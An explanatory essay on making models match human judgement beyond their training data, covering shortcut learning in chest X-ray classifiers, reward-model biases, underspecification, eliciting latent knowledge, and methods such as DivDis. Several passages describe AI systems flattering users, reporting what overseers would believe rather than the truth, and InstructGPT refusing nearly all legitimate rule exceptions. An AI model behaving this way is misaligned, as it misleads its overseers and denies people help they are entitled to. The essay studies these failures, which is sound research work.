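# Learning the reasons behind human labels so that a model matches human judgement in unfamiliar cases

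## What human labels leave undetermined

Many machine-learning systems learn a judgement from people. Radiologists mark X-rays as showing a disease or not, moderators mark comments as abusive or acceptable, and raters say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Developers then train a model to give the same labels, and they want it to keep agreeing with people on cases nobody has labelled. But many different rules fit any finite set of labels. A model can learn a wrong one, agree with people on every example that anyone checks, and then disagree with them on unfamiliar cases.

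*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "distributional shift", where a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, as one of five practical problems. Its example is a cleaning robot that learns its habits in an office and then goes to work on a factory floor. Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned about bad decisions that are "silent and unpredictable", since a model in unfamiliar conditions usually still gives a label, often a confident one, with no error message.

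### Fitting a model to labels

The *labelling function* is the mapping from a case to the judgement a person would give of it. (The next section covers which person, and in what frame of mind.) A dataset contains only samples of this function, never all of it, and a *rule* is any candidate for the function that produced them. The *training cases* are the labelled examples the model learned from, along with any others from the same source. An *unfamiliar case*, called "out of distribution" in the technical literature, comes from a source unlike that one. A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training cases but is not why people gave it.

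A classifier takes a case, such as an X-ray image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Training computes a penalty for each case, commonly the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's label. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty. This calculation doesn't use the person's reason for choosing the label.

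For chatbots the labels are usually comparisons, and developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, here for answers A and B to a prompt x:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a one-point lead for A means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%. Fitting finds the scoring function r that makes the recorded human choices most probable. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the fit equally good. This is harmless when the scores only rank answers to the same prompt. A larger gap, which classifiers share, is that a comparison records which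 answer won but not why. The scores are then used to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs, so the reward model's errors pass into the system that people use.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, each marked by a radiologist for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air around the lung. Suppose also that every patient with a collapsed lung already had a drain by the time of the X-ray, and nobody else had one. The lung rule labels an X-ray "collapsed" when the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall, and the drain rule does so when the X-ray shows a drain.

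| Lung | Drain in picture | Training X-rays | Radiologist's answer | Lung rule | Drain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Yes | 400 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Normal | No | 600 | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Collapsed | No | 0 | Collapsed | Collapsed | **Normal** |
| Normal | Yes | 0 | Normal | Normal | **Collapsed** |

Both rules get 1,000 out of 1,000. If the hospital labels ten times as many X-rays, the counts become 4,000 and 6,000, and the zeros stay zeros. Every label is exactly as probable under one rule as under the other, so the labels leave the relative plausibility of the two wherever it stood beforehand. (That starting point is the prior, which matters a good deal when it comes to recovering reasons nobody wrote down.)

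The standard check on a trained model does not distinguish the two rules either. Developers hold back some of the labelled cases, train on the rest, and count how often the model is right on the cases it has not seen. This is a good way to detect a model that has only memorised its examples. But 200 X-rays held back from this hospital will include roughly 80 of the kind in the first row and 120 of the kind in the second, and both rules will get all 200 right.

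Real data are seldom this clean. If ten of the 400 patients had no drain yet, the labels would favour the lung rule, but the drain rule would still score 99%, and an engineer could easily attribute the missing 1% to noise. Extra labels help in proportion to how often their source supplies cases where the rules disagree.

### The chest-drain case

The hospital above is made up, but the drain problem also occurs in real data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, audited a classifier built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The classifier was a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known network from 2017. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed very often had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then marked whether each collapsed lung in the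 test set had a drain, and the team scored the classifier on the two groups separately.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The overall AUC was 0.87, close to what CheXNet's developers had published. It was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, which kept the overall figure high. An untreated collapse can kill, whereas a drain means that someone has already found and treated the problem, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed it.

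A gap in scores does not by itself prove that the model used the drain, because patients with drains may have had larger collapses that were easier to see. Later work makes it hard to believe that this explains the whole gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a classifier was consistently more confident that a lung had collapsed when a drain was present, including in patients whose lungs had not collapsed. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) sorted 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital by the size of the collapse and the presence of a drain. Drains still affected the results, and in some subgroups they eliminated the established algorithms' ability to tell collapsed lungs from others.

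The Munich counts also show how well the shortcut can perform. Tubes appeared in 75% of the patients with one collapsed lung and in 13% of those with none. A rule based only on the tube would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.81, higher than the 0.778 reached by the best of the established algorithms, which were trained on public data.

### Shortcuts in current models

Medical models newer than CheXNet show some of the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. Five did better on images with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such advantage, but it was also no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so this result is weak evidence that it avoids the problem.

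In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal features of MedCLIP, one of the six, and found a much smaller gap, with 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is not clear evidence of progress, because the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another model, and when the team inspected five images, three labelled "no drain" plainly showed one. General-purpose models also use shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports that leading models of the time, including GPT-5, often answered questions about medical images correctly even with the images removed.

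Length is the best-documented shortcut in reward models. Raters choose the longer answer more often than not, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality, and that further training on their scores greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the original data. But sometimes length is the reason for the rater's choice. A person who asks for a thorough explanation, for example, may prefer the longer answer because it explains more. The same paper cites experiments in which two methods of removing the link between length and reward lowered overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people did want the longer response.

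Human labels can also reward sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed to the excessive agreeableness of its 2025 update to GPT-4o. Written principles do not automatically prevent this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model had expressed under guidance from a written constitution. The constitution discouraged sycophancy, but the fitted reward for it was still positive.

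*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes work that traces reliance on such a feature to comparisons that favour it on average and to a correlation between it and the qualities that matter. The drain is purely an example of correlation, since radiologists don't mistake the tube for a collapsed lung. But raters may themselves favour flattery, and a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will then flatter too.

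### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result behind these cases. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* when the procedure could return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training source. Which of these models it returns depends on accidents of training.

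One example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Infected people each pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early counts determine only that rate, not β and D separately. An epidemic with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at a rate of 0.2, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%.

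Large networks behave the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point and the order of its examples. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not predict its score on the pixelated one.

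The language experiment is closer to human judgement. The team trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The team then tested them on sentences in which the wording alone determines whom the pronoun refers to, and measured how much each version relied on the gender stereotype of a profession instead. The correlation with real employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions, and accuracy did not predict which versions relied more on stereotypes.

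D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the shortcut carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already suspected. The most accurate rule on the training source uses the ink, so every retrained copy will tend to use it. The problem with chest drains is probably largely structural too, since a small lung collapse is harder to see than a tube. Retraining with new seeds and looking for disagreement will expose underspecification, but it will miss a shortcut that all the copies share. Methods discussed later try to improve on this chance variation by generating rival rules deliberately.

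Reward models have both problems. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 of them per task and model size, varying only the random seeds. Their agreement with human preferences on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two reward models whose base models came from different pretraining runs picked different outputs as the best of 16 more than half the time, for both summaries and chatbot answers. Training a language model against one of the reward models made the reward models' scores differ more, because the language model produced outputs unlike any the raters had compared. So a developer can create unfamiliar cases by using the reward model in training. Averaging several reward models helped but did not remove the errors they shared.

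*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports the same instability on a smaller scale. Ten reward models built on the same frozen base and trained on the same data gave substantially different scores to the same answers.

Where human labels leave a model's judgement undetermined, its earlier training partly determines it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two open language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama ones initially favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while the Gemma ones favoured words about communion, such as affection. More preference data narrowed the difference, as one would expect where the comparisons bear on it. In one pair of published reward models, a striking gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons.

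### New combinations and broken concepts

Cases can be unfamiliar in two ways. The first is a new combination of familiar features, such as a collapsed lung without a drain. Any radiologist can label such a case at once, but the training data happened to include none. A few dozen of these labels would distinguish a rule that detects the collapsed lung from one that detects the drain.

A patient who has had a lung removed may have air in that side of the chest, but there is no lung there to collapse. "Has the lung come away from the chest wall?" was a good question for every patient in the training set, but it makes no sense for this one. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when concepts that work in one description of the world break down in a richer one. His examples include "honour", which once guided conduct fairly clearly but has since split into several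 conflicting ideas.

Armstrong also defines splintering formally. A goal or label defined in the old concepts has splintered if there is no simple way to carry it over to the new description, or if there are several simple ways and they disagree about cases that can actually arise. Without the restriction to simple ways, every goal or label would trivially splinter, since one can always write a rule that matches the old one except for a single named object. Armstrong leaves open how to measure simplicity.

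The two kinds of unfamiliar case need different approaches. With a new combination, the developer can ask a person and record the answer. With a splintered concept, the person may have no settled judgement and may have to work one out, and two careful people may reach different ones. A radiologist who knows that the question mattered because trapped air can press on the heart and the other lung at least has something to reason from, while a model given only the label "collapsed" does not.

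## Choosing which human judgement the model should reproduce

The labelling function gives the judgement a person would make of each case, but that definition doesn't specify who the person is or what they know. They might be tired, misinformed or looking at a bad picture. Someone has to decide which judgement the rule should match before anyone can ask whether a model has learned the right one.

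### Three targets

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, and a person watches through a camera and labels each video according to whether the diamond is still there. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal, the person will label the video "present".

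A designer could want the model to reproduce any of three things. The *actual label* is the one people would give, mistakes included. The *informed label* is the one they would give if they knew everything relevant. The third is the truth people were trying to record.

| Case | Actual label | Informed label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera works and the diamond is there | Present | Present | Present |
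| A thief has hacked the camera, and the sensor logs plainly show it | Present | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief has hacked the camera, and the logs show it only through a long calculation that the person gets wrong | Present | Present | Stolen |

In the last row, "knew everything relevant" means having all the evidence, but not necessarily drawing the right conclusion from it. If it included knowing the conclusion, the informed label for a factual question would be the true answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives a more familiar case, in which someone has an entire attempted mathematical proof but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct.

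The right target depends on the job. A model that forecasts how customers will rate a film should reproduce their actual ratings, even unreasonable ones. The vault's owner wants the model to report the truth. For a question such as whether a joke is too cruel for a children's programme, there may be no truth apart from what well-informed people would say, so the informed label is the natural choice. Developers can directly collect only actual labels, so they have to infer the other two targets from those.

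### The human simulator and the direct translator

The vault system in Christiano and colleagues' example contains a *predictor*, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given footage and a plan. If it can predict the footage that follows a hack, it presumably represents the hack in its internal calculations. The developers add a *reporter*, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough that people are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't follow.

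Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. This may take some work, since the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan.

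Both reporters give the right answer whenever the person does, so they get the same penalty on every correctly labelled training case, just like the lung rule and the drain rule. They differ when the camera is unreliable. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it, and the human simulator must give the same answer in both.

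In one respect, this problem is worse than the one with the chest drain. The X-ray labels fit both rules equally well, but labels that contain human mistakes fit the simulator better than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces the mistakes. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore strengthens the evidence for the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both points. In its setting, an evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's best guess. The first theorem covers an evaluator whose mistakes in training follow a pattern that a model can learn. Every model that earns the maximum reward in all conditions is then a simulator of the evaluator. The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.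 For example, an engineer might label every training snippet of code correctly but later miss a subtle, planted bug. Any training method that is indifferent between equally capable models may then produce the simulator.

The second theorem establishes only a possibility and gives no probability. It also leaves room for methods that select the translator on other grounds, such as what they find inside the model. Even a perfect translator reports only what the model believes, so if the thief has fooled the predictor too, the translator will report that the diamond is there. Friedl and colleagues therefore distinguish honesty, which is reporting one's own best guess, from truthfulness, and they prove that the two coincide only for a model with enough information and capability.

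It is less clear how far trained models copy their labellers' mistakes in practice. In *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) prove that plain fine-tuning of a strong model on a weaker model's answers involves a trade-off. The strong model copies the errors in those answers if training pulls it hard towards them, and fails to learn what they were supposed to teach if training holds it close to its original behaviour. In one demonstration, a small model answered questions in the style of a pirate and wrongly named John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. After fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 responded to a request for rhymes with pirate talk and no rhymes. When the team instead put the pirate answers in GPT-3.5's prompt as examples and asked it to answer afresh, it talked like a pirate and named the right actor.

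The proof covers a simplified case that fits the answer to each prompt separately, so random mistakes cannot cancel out across prompts as they often do in ordinary training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which strong models avoided some of the errors of the weaker models that had labelled their training data. The errors that survive tend to be systematic, because a simple pattern such as "agree with the user" accounts for many labels at once.

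### Separating values from errors

A designer who wants to get the informed label by removing mistakes from the actual labels must know which labels are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to identify them.

A rater comparing two plainly worded chatbot answers picks the accurate one over the inaccurate one. The same rater picks an inaccurate, flattering answer over an accurate, blunt one. Each row below accounts for both choices.

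| What the rater wants | The rater's error | First choice without the error | Second choice without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistakes flattering answers for accurate ones | Accurate | Accurate, blunt |
| Flattery first, then accuracy | None | Accurate | Inaccurate, flattering |
| Bluntness first, then inaccuracy | Always picks the less wanted answer | Inaccurate | Accurate, blunt |

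The first two rows predict the same labels and call for opposite chatbots. The third is absurd, but it fits just as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R records what the person wants, and the *planner* p turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is π = p(R). Because some planner would produce π regardless of what the person wants, the behaviour doesn't rule out any R. This ambiguity is worse than the drain problem, which a few X-rays of the missing kinds would solve, because it remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

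Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual response when many fit, doesn't pick out a sensible account of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must be enough to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. But adding a line to that shortest program saying that whatever the person does is what they want gives a complete account in which the person makes no mistakes, and it is about as short as any account can be. A sensible account has to be longer, since it must also specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Simplicity doesn't exclude the third row of the table either. If −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R), so turning a sensible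 account into its opposite takes only two minus signs.

Parts of this argument are less rigorous than others. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible accounts are complex, though they support this with arguments from psychology. Still, I find nothing in the formal part that a designer could use to get around the problem. Asking the rater "Did the flattery sway you?" doesn't solve it by itself, because the answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting.

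The result does allow a designer to add assumptions about error. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no amount of observation could have supplied. Reward models already contain one such assumption, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats a rater's errors as random, and as rarer when one answer is much better than the other. Under that assumption, a rater who repeatedly picks flattery must value it, which is the second row of the table. A designer who assumes instead that people asking factual questions don't want to be misled will arrive at the first row. Either assumption could be wrong about a particular rater, and the designer couldn't tell from the labels.

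### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré work out what follows from assuming that people rate what they think they saw, even when they are mistaken. Their motivating example is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, the approval is good evidence that the evaluator wants the ball grasped.

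In the formal version, the evaluator cares about a set of features, each with a fixed weight:

rating = sum over features of (strength the evaluator believes is present × weight)

true value = sum over features of (strength actually present × weight)

The developer knows the ratings, the beliefs and the actual strengths, and has to find the weights. Suppose an engineer rates a piece of valid code at 2, having missed a security hole in it. The engineer believed the code was valid and had no hole, so validity has a weight of 2. The weight of a security hole could still be any number, and if it were set to a positive one, a model trained on the result might learn to add holes. Now suppose the engineer notices the hole in a second piece of valid code and rates it at −3. A security hole must then have a weight of −5, and the true value of the first piece is 2 − 5 = −3. The developer has corrected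 the first rating without the engineer being told about the mistake.

Lang and Forré prove exactly how much uncertainty about the true values remains in general. This uncertainty disappears if the actual features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. Roughly, the evaluator must have recognised each thing that matters at least once in the rated examples, but not necessarily every time it occurred. Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for some missing examples.

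Nobody has a list of the evaluator's beliefs, but a further theorem shows that the developer can use a richer model of the evaluator instead. This model must be able to represent every combination of values and ratings that the correct one can, and it must leave no uncertainty of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal features of a capable language model, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since such a prompt might change the language model's answers while its internal features still reflect what is true.

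Harris and colleagues take a less formal approach and describe the evaluator to the model in words. Each training prompt includes a note on the evaluator's failings, and after training the developer asks for the answer an ideal evaluator would want, which is an attempt at the informed label. In one experiment they trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, labelled with the slant. When they then asked for unbiased writing, a grading model judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without the labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only some of the decline.

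The second experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users' answers to one-digit addition problems, often even when the answers were wrong, and labelled each evaluator by how suggestible they were. When asked to satisfy an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without the labels. But three of the nine training runs did not improve. Both experiments also required the developers to know how the evaluator went wrong, which is the hard part with real raters.

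### How people judge exceptions to a rule

In the vault example, there is a fact about where the diamond is. Moral and social judgements often have no such fact to check, so the designer has to ask what people would say about a case that their rules didn't foresee. Psychologists have studied this question using an everyday rule, "no cutting in line".

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read stories set in a deli, an airport security line or a line for a bathroom, and said whether it was acceptable for someone to cut in line. The 25 stories included a customer who had dropped a spoon, a traveller whose flight left in 20 minutes and someone about to vomit. Participants also rated how much better or worse off various people would be, and what would happen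 if everyone in that situation cut in line.

If people applied the rule against cutting in line literally, they would reject every case. A slightly more detailed rule would let people cut when they don't want the main service, so a customer could ask for a new spoon but not buy a sandwich. That rule would split the stories into two distinct groups, but the actual approval rates were spread out, and the rule did not explain them. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone doing the same. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable influence.

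A correlation like this could arise because people who already disapprove of an act imagine worse consequences. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, avoided this problem by using a simulation to calculate the consequences. Their participants judged figures in a virtual world who left a line to reach water sooner, and the simulation calculated what would happen if every figure headed straight for the water. The simulated result was important in explaining the participants' judgements, along with the harm and benefit of the single act.

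For *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) put together 148 stories about three rules, with 149 to 403 participants for each rule. One was an invented pool rule for a summer camp, and its stories gave the rule's purpose.

| Rule | Story | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
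| No interfering with property | A man breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| No interfering with property | A man paints over a neighbour's mural because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| No cannonballing, because splashes would ruin the children's art | A small child jumps in with little noise and a big splash | 32% |
| No cannonballing, because noise would distract the art class | A child jumps in to escape a bee | 70% |

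The pool stories are the cleanest test of purpose because nobody could have learned the rule beforehand. In the first, the splash defeats the rule's purpose, and about two thirds of people said no. In the second, the jump presumably makes the noise the rule is meant to prevent, but most people allowed it anyway. A model that used only the rule's purpose would predict the majority verdict in the first story but not in the second. Jin and colleagues therefore propose that people making these judgements consider the purpose, whether the act is compatible with it, and what else is at stake.

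They turned that account into a series of questions for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, to answer before giving its verdict. Its F1 score, which balances missed exceptions against false ones, rose from 53.9 to 64.5. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, and always answering "no" would have scored 60.8%. The model improved mostly because it stopped refusing nearly every exception. When it explained its verdicts without the questions, 79% of the explanations quoted the rule and ignored the new circumstances. For example, it forbade a cannonball on a day when there was no art class to disturb. InstructGPT is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the stories remain a useful test because they vary the circumstances while keeping the rule fixed.

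The human evidence also comes from a narrow group of people. Jin and colleagues' participants all lived in the United States, and *How universal is universalization?* points out that the earlier evidence for the "what if everyone did it?" test came only from English-speaking US residents.

### When people disagree or have no settled view

Jin and colleagues scored models against the majority answer, so the splash story counts as a "no" even though 32% of people said yes. A designer could instead train on the individual votes. Under the penalty described earlier, the best prediction for a story with 32% "yes" votes is a 0.32 probability of "yes", so the model learns the split as well as the majority answer. Matching the majority and matching the split can conflict. The extra questions improved InstructGPT's verdicts, but the average gap between its probabilities and the human shares stayed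 at 0.38, while a baseline that did not use the story had a gap of 0.26.

Even when the split is known, someone has to set the threshold at which a lifeguard should let the child jump, and it should depend on which mistake is worse. The split also doesn't show why people disagreed. Awad and colleagues suspect that some of their participants took "main service" to cover anything the cashier hands over. A clearer question might resolve that kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't resolve one between people who agree on the facts and care about different things. In that case, the designer may have to choose whose judgement counts, for example that of the people the decision affects.

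Sometimes a single person has no stable answer to reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. In other experiments, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This is a particular problem for the informed label. If the verdict depends on the order in which someone learns the facts, there are several informed labels, and the designer has to pick a procedure for informing people before the model has a definite label to match.

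A model can also refer a case to a person, which helps when that person has the authority to settle it. Otherwise, the developer can settle it in a written policy, such as a model spec. The policy is then the developer's own decision, so a model's agreement with it is not evidence that the model has learned what people think.

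## Finding the different rules that fit the same labels

A developer can look for rival rules on purpose rather than hope that a new random seed produces one. The developer trains several rules that all fit the labels, while pushing them to differ on unlabelled cases. A person then labels a case where the rules differ, and the developer discards the rules that got it wrong. At the hospital with the chest drains, a radiologist might only have to label one X-ray showing a drain beside a healthy lung.

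Armstrong uses *concept extrapolation* for the wider task of extending a concept learned in one setting to another where, because of model splintering, it no longer works. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the task more narrowly. The developer has labelled cases from the old source and unlabelled cases from a new one, and wants a classifier that reproduces the intended concept on the new source. Since several concepts can fit these cases, a realistic aim is a short list of rules that includes the right one.

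### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use the chest-drain classifier as a motivating example. Their method, DivDis, trains one neural network with a shared body, which turns an image into features, and several small output layers called heads. Each head is a separate rule. Training minimises this total:

loss = Σᵢ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

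L_fit is the ordinary penalty for getting labelled cases wrong, and it applies to every head, so a rule that contradicts the labels can't survive. L_MI is the mutual information between the answers of two heads on the unlabelled cases:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

Here ŷᵢ is the answer of head i, and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were statistically independent. It equals zero when knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

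Rewarding disagreement directly would let a head rely on the drain and reverse its answers on the unlabelled X-rays. It would then disagree completely with the other head without having learned a new feature. A penalty on mutual information is as large for reversed answers as for copied ones. In the table, each head answers "collapsed" on half of the unlabelled X-rays.

| First head | Second head | Same answer on | Mutual information |
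|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Drain | 100% | 0.69 |
| Drain | Drain, reversed | 0% | 0.69 |
| Drain | Lung | 50% | 0 |

A head that answered "normal" to every unlabelled X-ray would also have zero mutual information with any other head. L_reg prevents this by penalising a head when its proportions of each answer are far from the expected proportions, which are often those in the labelled data. The developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

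After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' answers differ, and a person labels the top few. The developer keeps the head with the most correct answers. One correct label is enough to choose between two rules that disagree on that case. With eight rules and yes-or-no labels, choosing one takes at least three labels, because each label can at best halve the number of remaining rules. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

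They also describe a way to choose between the heads without new labels. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always matched the vehicle in training. A heat map of a training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Someone who knew the labels were about vehicles could pick the right head from this one image, even though both heads gave it the same label.

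The main experiments used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed the 240 mismatched pictures from its 4,795 training images, so that bird and background always matched, and supplied unlabelled pictures that included mismatches. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8%. Using new labels to pick the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background. DivDis scored 82.4%. With four new labels, it also did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

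The method has more trouble with features that are hard to learn. In another test, each image combined four small pictures, any of which predicted the label. The best of four heads scored 99.4% on the handwritten digit but only 53.4% on the photograph, where guessing would score 50% and an upper-bound model scored 68.7%. This matters for matching human judgement because the reason behind a label is often harder to detect than the shortcut.

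### HappyFaces and the mix rate

In 2022 Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong works, released a benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every unsmiling face has SAD. The labels could therefore refer to the expression or to the text. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and text. A method has to produce two classifiers, one for each meaning, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows.

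The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the face conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the method has fewer examples it can use to separate the two features. The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of word and face.

A score of 0.75 is close to chance. Half of the test images look like the labelled ones, so any reasonable classifier gets them right, and guessing on the other half adds 0.25. Two classifiers that both rely on the text also score 0.75, since they are right about the text every time and about the expression half the time.

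Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%. Its average over mix rates from 0% to 30%, known as the normalised area under the curve, was 0.903. The useful range starts at 0.75, which is near chance, so this average is about 60% of the way from there to a perfect score.

One reader of the announcement objected that the benchmark is a clustering task and has little to do with unfamiliar cases. On this view, a program could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance. Two groups would match the labelled images, and each of the two ways to pair the other groups with these gives one classifier. The reader didn't expect this simple method to win, because the sorting step ignores the labels.

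I think the objection is largely right about HappyFaces, where the designers had already decided that there were two features with two values each. Outside a benchmark, someone still has to determine which groups matter. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images of one 0 above another, labelled "zero", and one 1 above another, labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if the unlabelled images include a 0 above a 1, and between left and right if they include digits whose left and right halves don't match. The choice of unlabelled images therefore partly determines which rival rules a method will find.

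### Disagreement on selected cases

DivDis also has a weakness when the mix rate is low. Suppose the drain rule and the lung rule differ on only 10% of the unlabelled X-rays, with the exceptions split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. The mutual information between the rules is then about 0.37, so training penalises the correct pair and favours another pair that disagrees more often. *D-BAT*, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), has this problem more severely because it pushes models to disagree on as many of the extra cases as possible. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair gets the lowest possible penalty from D-BAT only at a mix rate of 100%. For DivDis, this happens only when the two features are independent, which means a mix rate of 50% if each answer is equally common.

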